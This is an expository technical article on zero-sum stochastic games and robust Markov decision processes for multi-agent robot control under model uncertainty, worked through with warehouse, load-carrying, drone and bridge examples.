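# Zero-sum stochastic games for robust multi-agent control under model uncertainty

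## Background: decision processes, model error and stochastic games

Robust multi-agent control is the design of decision rules for a group of agents, such as robots or vehicles, that must still work when the environment differs from the designer's model of it. One established way to find such rules is to add an imagined adversary. The agents form a protagonist team that tries to maximize its total reward, while the adversary chooses model errors or disturbances to minimize it. This is a zero-sum stochastic game because one side's gain is the other's loss and play runs over many steps in an environment whose state keeps changing. Such games combine the older theories of Markov decision processes, which deal with acting under chance, and matrix games, which deal with acting against an opponent.

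### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0 and less than 1. At each step the decision-maker observes the state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ at random, with odds that depend on $s$ and $a$ and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value at a state is the discounted reward it earns on average from there:

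$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. It can also be read as the probability that the process continues after each step, so $\gamma=0.9$ means a one-in-ten chance of stopping each time.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a three-state example that translates easily into a warehouse. Two robots carry crates together from a depot to a loading bay, through a north corridor or a south one. On every trip a cleaning machine occupies one of the two: the south corridor with probability $p$, the north with probability $1-p$. The robots cannot tell which until they have set out. If their corridor is free they reach the bay, where they earn 1; if not, they get stuck and earn nothing. Either way they return to the depot on the next step. Suppose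 they go north with probability $x$. Their value at the depot is then

$$v(\text{depot})=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\big[\,xp+(1-x)(1-p)\,\big],$$

where the bracket is the chance of a successful trip and $\gamma^2$ appears because a round trip takes two steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ the factor in front is about 4.74.

The best achievable value in any MDP satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

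which has exactly one solution. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting point. So a lone decision-maker who knows the probabilities never needs to randomise and never needs to remember the past. The robots should always go north if $p$ is above one half and always south if it is below.

### When the model is wrong

In practice the designer has to estimate $p$. Suppose they watch 100 trips and find the machine in the south corridor on 55 of them. The nominal model, meaning the model the designer believes, then has $p=0.55$. Its optimal policy is always to go north, with a predicted value of 2.61. If the true $p$ is 0.45, about two standard errors away, always going north yields only 2.13, and the best policy is to go south, which yields 2.61.

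Longer tasks are more sensitive to model error because errors in the transition probabilities compound. In a second example of Grand-Clément's, with two decisions in a row, the return contains products of the transition probabilities at successive steps. Optimisation also adds bias, because a maximiser choosing among many actions of similar quality tends to pick those whose values happen to be overestimated. *Robust control of Markov decision processes with uncertain transition matrices* (*Operations Research*, 2005) starts from the observation that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, while in many practical problems the estimates are far from accurate.

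In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers to swing a simulated 1 kg pendulum upright and hold it there. One used standard reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The other learned against a simulated "disturber" that pushed the pendulum in the least helpful way. The standard controller needed fewer swings on the training pendulum. But when Morimoto and Doya tripled the weight and raised the friction thirtyfold, the standard controller could no longer get the pendulum up, while the one trained against the disturber could. This test used only one altered pendulum, and the change was large, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

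Training with added random noise may not be enough because, as Morimoto and Doya point out, the error from a wrong model is correlated over time. A pendulum that is heavier than the model assumes is heavier at every instant. Independent shocks tend to cancel, so they do not imitate this error, whereas an opponent that can push the same way every time does.

### Matrix games and the minimax theorem

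The simplest setting with an opponent is the zero-sum matrix game. The row player picks a row of a table, the column player simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the amount the column player pays the row player. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one face of a coin, and the row player wins 1 if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
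|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

If Row has to commit to one face and Column finds out, Row loses 1. If Column has to commit and Row finds out, Row wins 1. So with fixed choices, Row can guarantee itself at most −1, Column can't guarantee holding Row below +1, and the result depends on who moves first.

Randomising removes the difference. Let Row show heads with probability $x$. Row's expected payoff is $2x-1$ against heads and $1-2x$ against tails, and a well-informed Column picks the smaller of the two, $-|2x-1|$. At $x=0.6$ that is −0.2; at $x=0.5$ it is 0, the best Row can do. By the same arithmetic Column can hold Row to 0 by playing half and half. The two guarantees now meet. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always do. For any payoff table $M$, with $x$ and $y$ ranging over the players' probability distributions,

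$$\max_x \min_y\; x^{\top}My \;=\; \min_y \max_x\; x^{\top}My .$$

By the minimax theorem, the max-min and min-max expected payoffs of a zero-sum matrix game $M$ are equal when both players may randomize. This common number is the value of the game, $\mathrm{val}(M)$. A pair of distributions that are optimal for their respective players is a saddle point, meaning neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

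Solving the game means finding the largest number $V$ such that some distribution over rows has an expected payoff of at least $V$ against every column. This is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. For rock, paper, scissors, the solution is to play each move with probability one third, and the value is 0.

The warehouse becomes a game of this kind if the designer knows nothing about $p$ and lets an opponent place the cleaning machine. The robots succeed when they and the machine are in different corridors, so the game is matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, and its value is one half. By tossing a coin before each trip, the robots secure 2.37 whatever the machine does, whereas always going north guarantees nothing. If the nominal model is right, however, the robots that toss a coin give up about 9% of the 2.61 they could have had.

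### Stochastic games

A stochastic game, or Markov game, is a decision process with a matrix game in every state. In the two-player zero-sum case, the protagonist picks an action $a$ and the adversary simultaneously picks an action $b$. The protagonist receives $r(s,a,b)$, the adversary receives $-r(s,a,b)$, and the next state follows the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. Littman points out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this model reduces to an MDP when the adversary has only one action, and to a matrix game when there is only one state.

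Each player now has to weigh the immediate payoff against the state in which the choice will leave the game. Lloyd Shapley solved the problem in 1953 in *Stochastic Games*. In modern notation, the value of the game from each state satisfies

$$v(s)=\mathrm{val}_{a,b}\Big[\,r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the value of a matrix game in which each entry is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Shapley proved that this system of equations has exactly one solution and that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. Under these strategies, each player plays an optimal mixed strategy for the current state's matrix game.

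Shapley's version had no discount factor. Instead, every pair of moves had a positive probability of ending the game, as Kalogiannis (2021) explains in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. If that probability is never below $\sigma$ and no single payoff exceeds $M$, the expected total cannot exceed $M/\sigma$. A constant stopping probability of $1-\gamma$ gives the discounted game. The solution is unique because the value of a matrix game changes by no more than $d$ when no entry changes by more than $d$. Future values enter the entries with weight $\gamma$, so applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two candidate solutions brings them closer together. The equation therefore cannot have two different solutions, and repeated substitution converges to the only one.

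A variant of the warehouse shows the recursion at work. Let a trip take one step, let a delivery earn 1, and let an opponent place the machine each time. A blocked trip earns nothing and the robots try again. The south corridor is long, however, and a delivery through it drains the batteries and ends the day. Take $\gamma=\tfrac12$ and write $v$ for the value at the depot. The matrix game there is:

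| | Machine in the north | Machine in the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots go north** | $v/2$ | $1+v/2$ |
| **Robots go south** | $1$ | $v/2$ |

Setting $v$ equal to the value of this table gives $v=3-\sqrt5\approx0.76$. If only one trip were possible, both sides would choose each corridor half the time and the value would be one half. When later trips also count, a delivery is worth 1.38 through the north and 1 through the south, so the opponent guards the north 62% of the time. The robots go north on only 38% of trips, even though a delivery there is worth more.

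Optimal policies in these games may thus need to be random, which is never necessary in an MDP. However, Littman notes that a deterministic policy does as well as any other when the players take turns and see each other's moves.

It is easier to measure how well a fixed policy does against its worst opponent, because a player whose opponents all follow fixed rules based only on the current state faces an ordinary MDP (Neyman, *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*). Littman used this fact to test learned policies in a simulated game of soccer on a four-by-five grid, with one player a side and five moves available to each. Two policies came from Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates the long-run value of each action. The other two came from minimax-Q, Littman's modification, which replaces the maximum over actions with the value of a matrix game, as in Shapley's equation.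 All four won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%. An optimal policy should break even in a symmetric game, so a million steps of training had not been enough, but the minimax-Q policies clearly did better against their challengers, a difference that the games against the random opponent had not shown.

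### Several agents

With $n$ agents, the joint state $s=(s^1,\dots,s^n)$ lists the agents' individual states, together with anything else relevant in the environment, and the joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$ lists their actions. Rewards and transitions depend on the full joint state and joint action. The number of joint states and actions grows quickly with $n$. Littman's soccer game has $20\times19\times2=760$ arrangements of two players and a ball. Ten robots that can each occupy any of 100 cells have $10^{20}$ joint states, and if each robot has five moves, they have nearly ten million joint actions in each state.

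A team with a single objective can look like one decision-maker whose actions are the joint actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls this correct for a central planner but "silently false for independent learners". The problem arises when optimal joint actions tie. Suppose $p=\tfrac12$ in the warehouse, so north and south are equally good, but the two robots are carrying one crate and must choose the same corridor. The joint-action MDP lists both "both north" and "both south" as optimal without specifying which one each robot should follow. The robots' guaranteed 2.37 relied on a shared coin. If each robot flips its own coin instead, they choose different corridors on half their trips.

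### Line of descent

Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, judge Shapley's 1953 model to be the first general dynamic model of a game. Work on uncertain transition probabilities came from operations research. Silver (1963) treated them in a technical report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Ten years later, Satia and Lave published *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, which covers Bayesian and game-theoretic versions of the problem and gives algorithms for the worst-case probabilities. In the 1970s, control engineers found that optimal control theory handled model uncertainty poorly, and in 1989 Tamer Başar formulated robust control as a zero-sum dynamic game between the controller and the uncertainty. Zaman, Laurière and colleagues (2024), who include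 Başar, describe this as the first such formulation in *Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Littman's 1994 soccer paper brought Markov games into machine learning. Morimoto and Doya, in a 2000 conference paper and a 2005 journal article, combined the robust control game with reinforcement learning, so that a single-agent controller could learn its policy and its worst disturbance together. As late as 2024, Zaman and colleagues found no significant work on learning algorithms with proven guarantees for the robust control of very large teams.

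## How model uncertainty becomes an opponent's moves

A designer who doubts the nominal model can replace it with an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, a collection of transition models that the evidence allows, and look for a policy that does as well as possible under the worst of them. Treat the team for now as one controller that observes the joint state $s$ and picks the joint action $a$. Write $R(\pi,P)$ for the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the true transition probabilities are $P$. The robust value is

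$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}\;R(\pi,P),$$

and the problem of finding a policy that attains it is a robust Markov decision process. The adversary does the minimising.

In this form, the team announces a complete policy and the adversary replies with a complete model, so each side acts only once. In a stochastic game, both sides move at every step. The adversary's single choice can be split into such moves only if its choice for one state does not restrict its choices for any other state. This condition is called rectangularity because, in a rectangle, each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the other. The kind of game that results depends on whether the independence holds only between states or also between the actions available in one state.

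### The adversary replies to each joint action

When the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, the designer specifies a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions for each pair $(s,a)$, and the adversary may choose from each set independently. Grand-Clément turns this problem into a turn-based game whose positions are the original states and all the pairs $(s,a)$. One step of the original process runs as follows.

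1. In state $s$ the team picks a joint action $a$. The game moves to position $(s,a)$, and the team earns nothing yet.
2. In position $(s,a)$ the adversary picks a distribution $p$ from $\mathcal U(s,a)$.
3. Chance draws the next state $s'$ from $p$, and the team earns $r(s,a,s')$.

Each original step now takes two moves, so the discount per move must be $\sqrt\gamma$, or about 0.949 when $\gamma=0.9$. The reward arrives on the second move, so it is discounted by an extra factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. Dividing every reward by $\sqrt\gamma$ restores the original return.

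For ten robots with five moves each, the construction adds nearly ten million positions to every joint state. Nobody has to store them, because the two moves fold into a single robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that under rectangularity this recursion gives the robust value, and that the team loses nothing by using deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Randomizing does not help because the adversary moves after the team's joint action is chosen. The adversary's worst distribution for a pair $(s,a)$ depends on the values of the next states but not on how often the team plays $a$. Each joint action therefore has a fixed worst-case score, and no random mixture of scores exceeds the highest one.

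An example with two joint actions shows how the worst case can change a decision. A team of robots carries a load and can move fast or slow. Moving fast earns 3 a step, with a probability of 0.1 of dropping the load. Moving slowly earns 2, with a drop probability of 0.05. A drop ends all reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. A team that always takes an action with reward $r$ and drop probability $q$ has a value satisfying $v=r+0.9(1-q)v$, so

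$$v=\frac{r}{1-0.9\,(1-q)}.$$

Now let the adversary raise the drop probability as far as 0.3 for fast and 0.10 for slow.

| Joint action | Nominal drop probability | Nominal value | Worst drop probability | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.10 | 15.79 | 0.30 | 8.11 |
| Slow | 0.05 | 13.79 | 0.10 | 10.53 |

Fast is optimal under the nominal model, but slow is optimal under the robust criterion. Switching between them does not help, because one fast step followed by slow ones guarantees only $3+0.63\times10.53=9.63$, which is below the robust value of 10.53. Compared with fast, slow lowers the team's value by 2.00 if the nominal model is right and raises it by 2.42 if the pessimistic one is.

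### Both sides move at once

Errors in different actions often have a common cause. In the warehouse example the cleaning machine is in the south corridor with probability $p$, and this one number sets the odds of success both for going north and for going south. A set that is rectangular only by state can express the link. It is a product of sets $\mathcal U(s)$, one for each state, and a member of $\mathcal U(s)$ is a full list of next-state distributions, one per joint action. The adversary has to settle the whole list before it learns which action the team will take, so the two sides in effect move simultaneously. The Bellman equation becomes

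$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

where the team now maximises over probability distributions on its joint actions. States need no augmentation and the discount stays at $\gamma$.

When $p$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the warehouse problem is again matching pennies. The team's best worst-case value is $\max_x\min_p\,[xp+(1-x)(1-p)]=\tfrac12$, which it attains only by randomising with $x=\tfrac12$. The team may therefore have to randomise when it faces an uncertainty set of this kind.

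The choice between the two kinds of set affects the answer even when the uncertainty is modest. After 100 observed trips, an interval of two standard errors puts $p$ between 0.45 and 0.65. With one shared $p$, the coin toss guarantees a success rate of 0.5 and a value of 2.37. If the designer instead treats the two corridors as separate pairs of state and action, the adversary can use $p=0.45$ against north and $p=0.65$ against south, so the worst-case success rates are 0.45 and 0.35. The robots then always go north, and the guarantee falls to 2.13. The separate sets allow combinations that cannot occur, since the machine cannot be in each corridor more than half the time.

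This problem arises in teams whenever a fault belongs to one member. Suppose exactly one of two robots has a broken gripper, nobody knows which, and the team must choose one to lift a crate. If the team chooses by a shared coin toss, it succeeds half the time. But an adversary that sets the fault separately for each joint action can always put it in the robot that lifts, so the guaranteed success rate drops to zero.

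Unlike in matching pennies, the order of commitment does not matter when the uncertainty set is rectangular by state, closed and convex (containing every mixture of its members). The max-min and min-max values are then equal, and there is a saddle point, a policy $\pi^\star$ and a model $P^\star$ such that $\pi^\star$ is optimal for $P^\star$ and $P^\star$ is worst for $\pi^\star$. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't prove this directly, because the discounted return contains products of probabilities at successive steps and so is not linear in either the policy or the model. Grand-Clément's proof works one state at a time. With the values of the next states held fixed, the expression inside the Bellman equation is linear in the team's probabilities and linear in the adversary's, so a minimax theorem applies in each state. Because the set is rectangular, the adversary can then combine its minimisers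 for the separate states into one model in the set.

If the adversary's options in a state have $d$ independent dimensions, the team can also reach the robust value by mixing at most $d+1$ joint actions. The warehouse has $d=1$, so two joint actions are enough. The same is true of a ten-robot team with millions of joint actions and a single unknown parameter in each state, although its members must share the random draw.

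When $\mathcal U(s)$ is a polytope, the adversary can restrict itself to the corners. The robust process is then a stochastic game with finitely many moves for each player, as *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) points out, and Shapley's equation applies unchanged. In the warehouse, the corners are $p=0$ and $p=1$, which recovers the two-by-two table of matching pennies.

### Where the game and the decision problem differ

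Grand-Clément attaches two caveats to the equivalence between robust decision processes and stochastic games, both about what the players may do.

In a stochastic game, the adversary may use a mixed strategy, drawing its model at random from the uncertainty set. Next-state probabilities enter the Bellman equation linearly, so a random draw has the same effect as the average of the models drawn. If the set is convex, it already contains that average, and randomising gives the adversary no new options. If the adversary replies to each joint action, randomising doesn't help it even when the set isn't convex, because a mixture is never worse for the team than the worst model in it.

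The other caveat is that players of a stochastic game see each other's past moves, so the adversary can adapt to everything that has happened and the team can see which distributions the adversary has used. In a robust decision process, the adversary picks its model once, before play starts, and the team sees only states and its own actions. With discounting and closed, convex sets, this difference is harmless because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

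The warehouse shows what happens without convexity. Suppose the cleaning machine always stays in the same corridor, so that $p$ is either 0 or 1, and the adversary must choose which at the start. The robots can toss a coin for the first trip, see whether they got through, and take the open corridor from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$ this guarantees

$$\gamma\Big(\tfrac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)\approx4.29,$$

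against 2.37 for the best policy without memory. Allow $p$ any fixed value in between and the advantage disappears. The adversary chooses $p=\tfrac12$, and past trips carry no information about the next one. If the adversary can move the machine before every trip, the guarantee is also 2.37, even when $p$ may only be 0 or 1.

The problem is more serious when the objective is long-run average reward instead of discounted reward. Optimal play in simultaneous-move games can then depend on the opponent's entire history of moves, which the adversary in a robust decision process may not use, so theorems about these games do not automatically apply to robust decision processes.

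### Choosing the set and its radius

The designer usually starts from an estimated distribution $\hat p$ for each pair $(s,a)$ and allows every distribution within some distance of it, called the radius. Three ways of measuring distance are common, and the table gives the radius at which each would produce the worst cases in the load-carrying example.

| Set | Distributions $p$ it contains | The adversary's best use of it | Radius for fast (0.1 to 0.3) | Radius for slow (0.05 to 0.10) |
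|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation ball | $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\lvert p(s')-\hat p(s')\rvert\le\rho$ | Move probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Contamination set | $p=(1-\varepsilon)\hat p+\varepsilon q$, with $q$ arbitrary | Send the team to the worst next state with probability $\varepsilon$ | 0.22 | 0.053 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball | $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le\rho$ | Reweight each next state by $e^{-v(s')/\beta}$, where $\beta$ depends on $\rho$ | 0.154 | 0.021 |

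(The last two columns use natural logarithms, and the reweighting formula is for rewards that do not depend on the next state.)

In a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius, an event with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero. If the robots have tried moving fast ten times without dropping the load, and the designer uses the observed frequency as $\hat p$, the adversary cannot cause a drop, whereas it could with a total variation ball or a contamination set. The Kullback-Leibler ball does have computational advantages, because the inner minimisation reduces to a search over the single number $\beta$. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that their robust algorithm with Kullback-Leibler bounds has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion. According to Iyengar, sets built from confidence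 regions increase the computation by a factor that typically grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

At radius zero the adversary has no choice, so the team solves the nominal problem. As the radius grows, the guarantee falls steadily, but the policy changes only at certain thresholds. To find one such threshold, suppose the adversary raises the drop probabilities by a fraction $\kappa$ of the full increases of 0.2 and 0.05.

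| $\kappa$ | Worst-case value, fast | Worst-case value, slow | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.79 | 13.79 | Fast |
| 0.1 | 14.42 | 13.38 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 10.71 | 11.94 | Slow |
| 1 | 8.11 | 10.53 | Slow |

The robots switch at $\kappa\approx0.24$, when the adversary can raise the drop probability by about 0.05 for fast and 0.01 for slow. Beyond that point, a larger radius lowers the guaranteed value but does not change what the robots do.

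A larger radius does not always make the team more careful. If the adversary may add the same amount to both drop probabilities, fast remains the better choice at every radius. For example, adding 0.2 to each gives a value of 8.11 for fast and 6.15 for slow. A contamination set with a common $\varepsilon$ has a similar effect. Its worst next state is always the one with the load on the floor, which has value zero, so the robust equation is the nominal one with the discount factor reduced from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$. A team that expects to drop the load soon has more reason to collect a reward of 3 now than to protect later rewards. Slow is better in the original example only because the designer is much less certain about fast.

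Data can justify such a difference. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann and colleagues, 2010) uses an observed history to build the uncertainty set as a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. The optimal policy for this set then earns at least its robust value in the real system with at least that probability. Suppose the robots dropped the load once in ten fast runs and four times in eighty slow ones. Adding two standard errors to each frequency gives upper limits of about 0.29 and 0.10, almost exactly the worst cases assumed above. The normal approximation is crude with only one drop in the fast runs, and an exact interval would be wider. More fast runs might well reverse the decision again.

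The guarantee is one-sided, so a policy can do much better than its robust value, and it may reach that value even if the true model lies outside the set. A radius chosen for 95% confidence can therefore be more conservative than the designer intended.

### What rectangularity gives up

Two drones carry a package to a site and fly back in a steady wind of unknown direction. They complete a leg with probability 0.9 in a tailwind and 0.6 in a headwind. The wind helps on one leg and hurts on the other, so the mission succeeds with probability $0.9\times0.6=0.54$ whichever way the wind blows. But the outward and return legs are different states, and a rectangular uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the wind separately in each. It chooses a headwind both times, which lowers the predicted success rate to 0.36. A robust planner would therefore send a truck that succeeds with probability 0.45,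 although the drones are better in either wind.

Many physical errors, such as excess weight, friction, battery wear and a miscalibrated sensor, persist across states as this wind does. Iyengar warned that the rectangular adversary "is not always appropriate" and considered the assumption particularly troublesome for problems without a final step.

Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed, convex set of models, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the set is rectangular by state. If there are at least two states and two actions, the same condition is also necessary and sufficient to guarantee a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. A particular non-rectangular problem may still be easy to solve.

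Without rectangularity, even computing a given policy's worst case can be hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a problem in which the team has no decisions. A token moves along the one-way links of a network with $n$ points, and the team earns 1 each time the token is at its starting point. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities to keep the token away, but the probabilities on the links into each point must sum to 1, just as those on the links out of it do. This constraint ties the choices at different points together and forces the token to return within $n$ steps on average. The team's discounted total is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary can hold the team to that bound only if the network contains a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so computing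 the worst case is NP-hard too. No known algorithm solves all large instances of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Without the constraint on incoming links, the adversary's problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

Researchers have looked for structured sets between the two extremes. In the $r$-rectangular sets of *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), every next-state distribution is a known weighted mixture of $r$ common factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently. One factor, such as the weather, can affect many states. An optimal deterministic policy exists, and it is also optimal when the factors are fixed at the adversary's worst choice. Grand-Clément shows that the effect of sharing factors depends on the rewards. If rewards do not vary with the next state, each stationary policy has the same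 worst-case value as under a set that is fully rectangular by state and action, so sharing factors does not make the guarantee less pessimistic. If rewards do vary with the next state, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with a single factor.

Rationing the adversary works better in some problems. In a model known as "lightning does not strike twice", the adversary may depart from the nominal model at most $k$ times, and both sides know how many departures remain. With this count added to the state, the problem is again a turn-based game. The load-carrying example then has these values:

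| Departures left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value | 15.79 | 13.79 | 13.17 | 12.67 | 10.53 |

The possibility of a single departure is enough to make the team move slowly. The adversary never uses that departure, because the team could then move fast for as long as it still held the load, and its value would be 14.79 on average. Waiting holds the team to 13.79. The model's weakness is that the team must know when the adversary has used its departure, and an observed state usually does not reveal which distribution produced it.

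### Errors that stay fixed and errors that change

Whether rectangularity exaggerates the danger depends partly on how the real error changes over time. If the wind can turn while the drones are at the site, 0.36 is the correct worst case. Grand-Clément compares the fixed adversary with one that may choose a new model from the set at every step, and the outcome depends on how much the second adversary sees before choosing.

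An adversary that sees both the state and the joint action is as strong as a fixed adversary choosing from the smallest set of models that contains the original set and is rectangular by state and action. An adversary that sees only the state can hold a stationary policy to the same value as a fixed adversary choosing from the smallest such set that is rectangular by state. In both cases the team has an optimal policy that uses only the current state, because learning about the current model doesn't help it predict later ones. Fixed and changing adversaries therefore give the same robust value if the original set is closed and rectangular by state and action, or closed, convex and rectangular by state. The set in the warehouse example, where $p$ is 0 or 1, is not convex, and there the two values were 4.29 and 2.37.

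An adversary that must choose a model before seeing the current state is harder to analyse when the uncertainty set is not rectangular, because it has to act on a belief about the state and so faces a partially observable decision process. It can still gain by changing the model over time. Suppose a system has two states, and the team makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. One model always sends the system to the first state, the other always sends it to the second, and the adversary can also mix them. By alternating between the two models, the adversary changes the state at every step, so the team earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a start in the first state, the lowest discounted return it can force with a fixed mixture is about 4.99.

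*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to both players, whose decisions may each depend on the full history, on the state and time, or on the state alone, and gives conditions under which a Bellman equation exists. A designer must therefore decide separately which models are possible and whether the true model can change while the team operates.

### Other moves for the adversary

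The adversary can choose transition probabilities from a set, but researchers also let it interfere at other points in the loop between the team and its environment, with a separate limit on each kind of interference.

| What the adversary controls | How it enters the game | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A force on the system | The next state is $f(s,a,w)$, and the adversary picks $w$ | The size of $w$ |
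| The executed joint action | The system carries out $b$ instead of $a$ | The probability or size of the change |
| The team's observation | The team sees $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$ | The distance between $\hat s$ and $s$ |
| A member of the team | The adversary chooses that agent's part of the joint action | The number of agents it controls |

**Forces.** Morimoto and Doya's disturber was an adversary that applies forces. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* that model mismatch, sensor noise and environmental perturbations can all be treated as external disturbances, with the control inputs as protagonist and the disturbances as adversary. A force can imitate a model error. For example, an overweight load acts like an additional downward pull whose size depends on the motion. But the adversary can also push in ways that no load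 would, so a force limit high enough to cover the load also allows many disturbances that never happen. Control engineers often replace the hard limit with a quadratic penalty on the disturbance, as the section on linear systems explains.

A disturbance can threaten safety as well as reward. Li and colleagues require a safety condition to hold at every step, and their adversary can aim either to lower the reward or to violate the condition. Some states satisfy the condition now but allow a disturbance to force a violation later, whatever the team does. The maximal robust invariant set contains the states from which some policy can stay safe against every allowed disturbance. Inside this set, the team maximises its worst-case reward using only actions that keep it safe. Outside it, a violation may be unavoidable, so the team tries to minimise the violation.

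**Altered actions.** Li and colleagues credit Tessler and colleagues with two versions. In the probabilistic one, the adversary's joint action $b$ replaces the team's $a$ with probability $\alpha$. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected reward plus discounted future value of an action. The robust value satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_a\min_b\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,Q(s,b)\big].$$

The two choices enter separate terms, so it does not matter who moves first and the team need not randomise. In the noisy version, meant for continuous actions such as motor torques, the system executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$. The effect of $b$ then depends on $a$, and randomising can help. In the load-carrying example, if the adversary makes the robots let go of the load with probability 0.05 at each step, for no reward, the value of moving fast falls to 12.36 and that of moving slowly to 10.12. The interruption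 affects both actions alike, and the team still moves fast.

When the adversary alters observations, the transition probabilities are correct but the team acts on a false reading. Against a fixed team policy, the adversary still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose actions are the readings it can show. The team's problem is harder because, if the adversary can show the same reading in two different states, the team must respond the same way in both, and its choices are no longer independent from state to state. Rectangularity therefore fails on the team's side rather than the adversary's, and memory becomes useful again because earlier readings may help the team tell the two states apart.

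**Control of a member.** If the adversary permanently controls one known robot, the other robots play a zero-sum stochastic game against it, and no uncertainty set is needed. The adversary chooses only that robot's action, rather than replacing the whole joint action as in the probabilistic version above. The effect of its choice depends on what the other robots do, so they may have to act unpredictably. If they do not know which robot the adversary controls, that robot's identity is a hidden part of the state, and they can only infer it from behaviour.

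These adversaries all face a team with one shared objective. A later section covers experiments with them. The two forms of rectangularity also apply to agents with separate goals, as in the robust Markov games of *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024), where each agent guards against its own worst case.

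## What counts as a solution when the protagonist is a team

The previous section treated the team as one controller that picks the joint action. Robots that cannot stay in contact have to pick their actions separately, and can sometimes guarantee less as a result. This loss occurs only when the team needs to randomise. The team doesn't need to randomise when the adversary responds after seeing the joint action, so if every robot observes the joint state, the designer can give each robot its part of a deterministic policy before the mission starts. When both sides move at once, the team may need to randomise so that the adversary can't predict the joint action but the robots can still predict each other's actions.

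### Two bridges

Two robots have to cross a river by the same bridge. An adversary closes one of the two bridges at the moment the robots choose. The team earns 1 if both robots arrive at the open bridge and 0 otherwise. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses the same game with three coins in place of the bridges.

| | North closed | South closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Both go north** | 0 | 1 |
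| **Both go south** | 1 | 0 |
| **They split up** | 0 | 0 |

With a central controller, this is again the warehouse's game of matching pennies. The controller tosses a fair coin to send both robots north or both south, the adversary closes each bridge half the time, and the two policies form a saddle point at the robust value of $\tfrac12$. When the team acts through one controller, every finite game has a saddle point, because the controller is a single player whose actions are the joint actions. All saddle points of such a game have the same value. The team's policy from one saddle point and the adversary's policy from another also form a saddle point, so the designer doesn't have to guess which saddle point the adversary's policy will come from.

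Without the controller, let one robot go north with probability $x$ and the other with probability $y$, independently. They succeed with probability $xy$ if the south bridge is closed and $(1-x)(1-y)$ if the north bridge is. Their best guarantee is

$$\max_{x,y}\;\min\{xy,\;(1-x)(1-y)\}=\tfrac14 .$$

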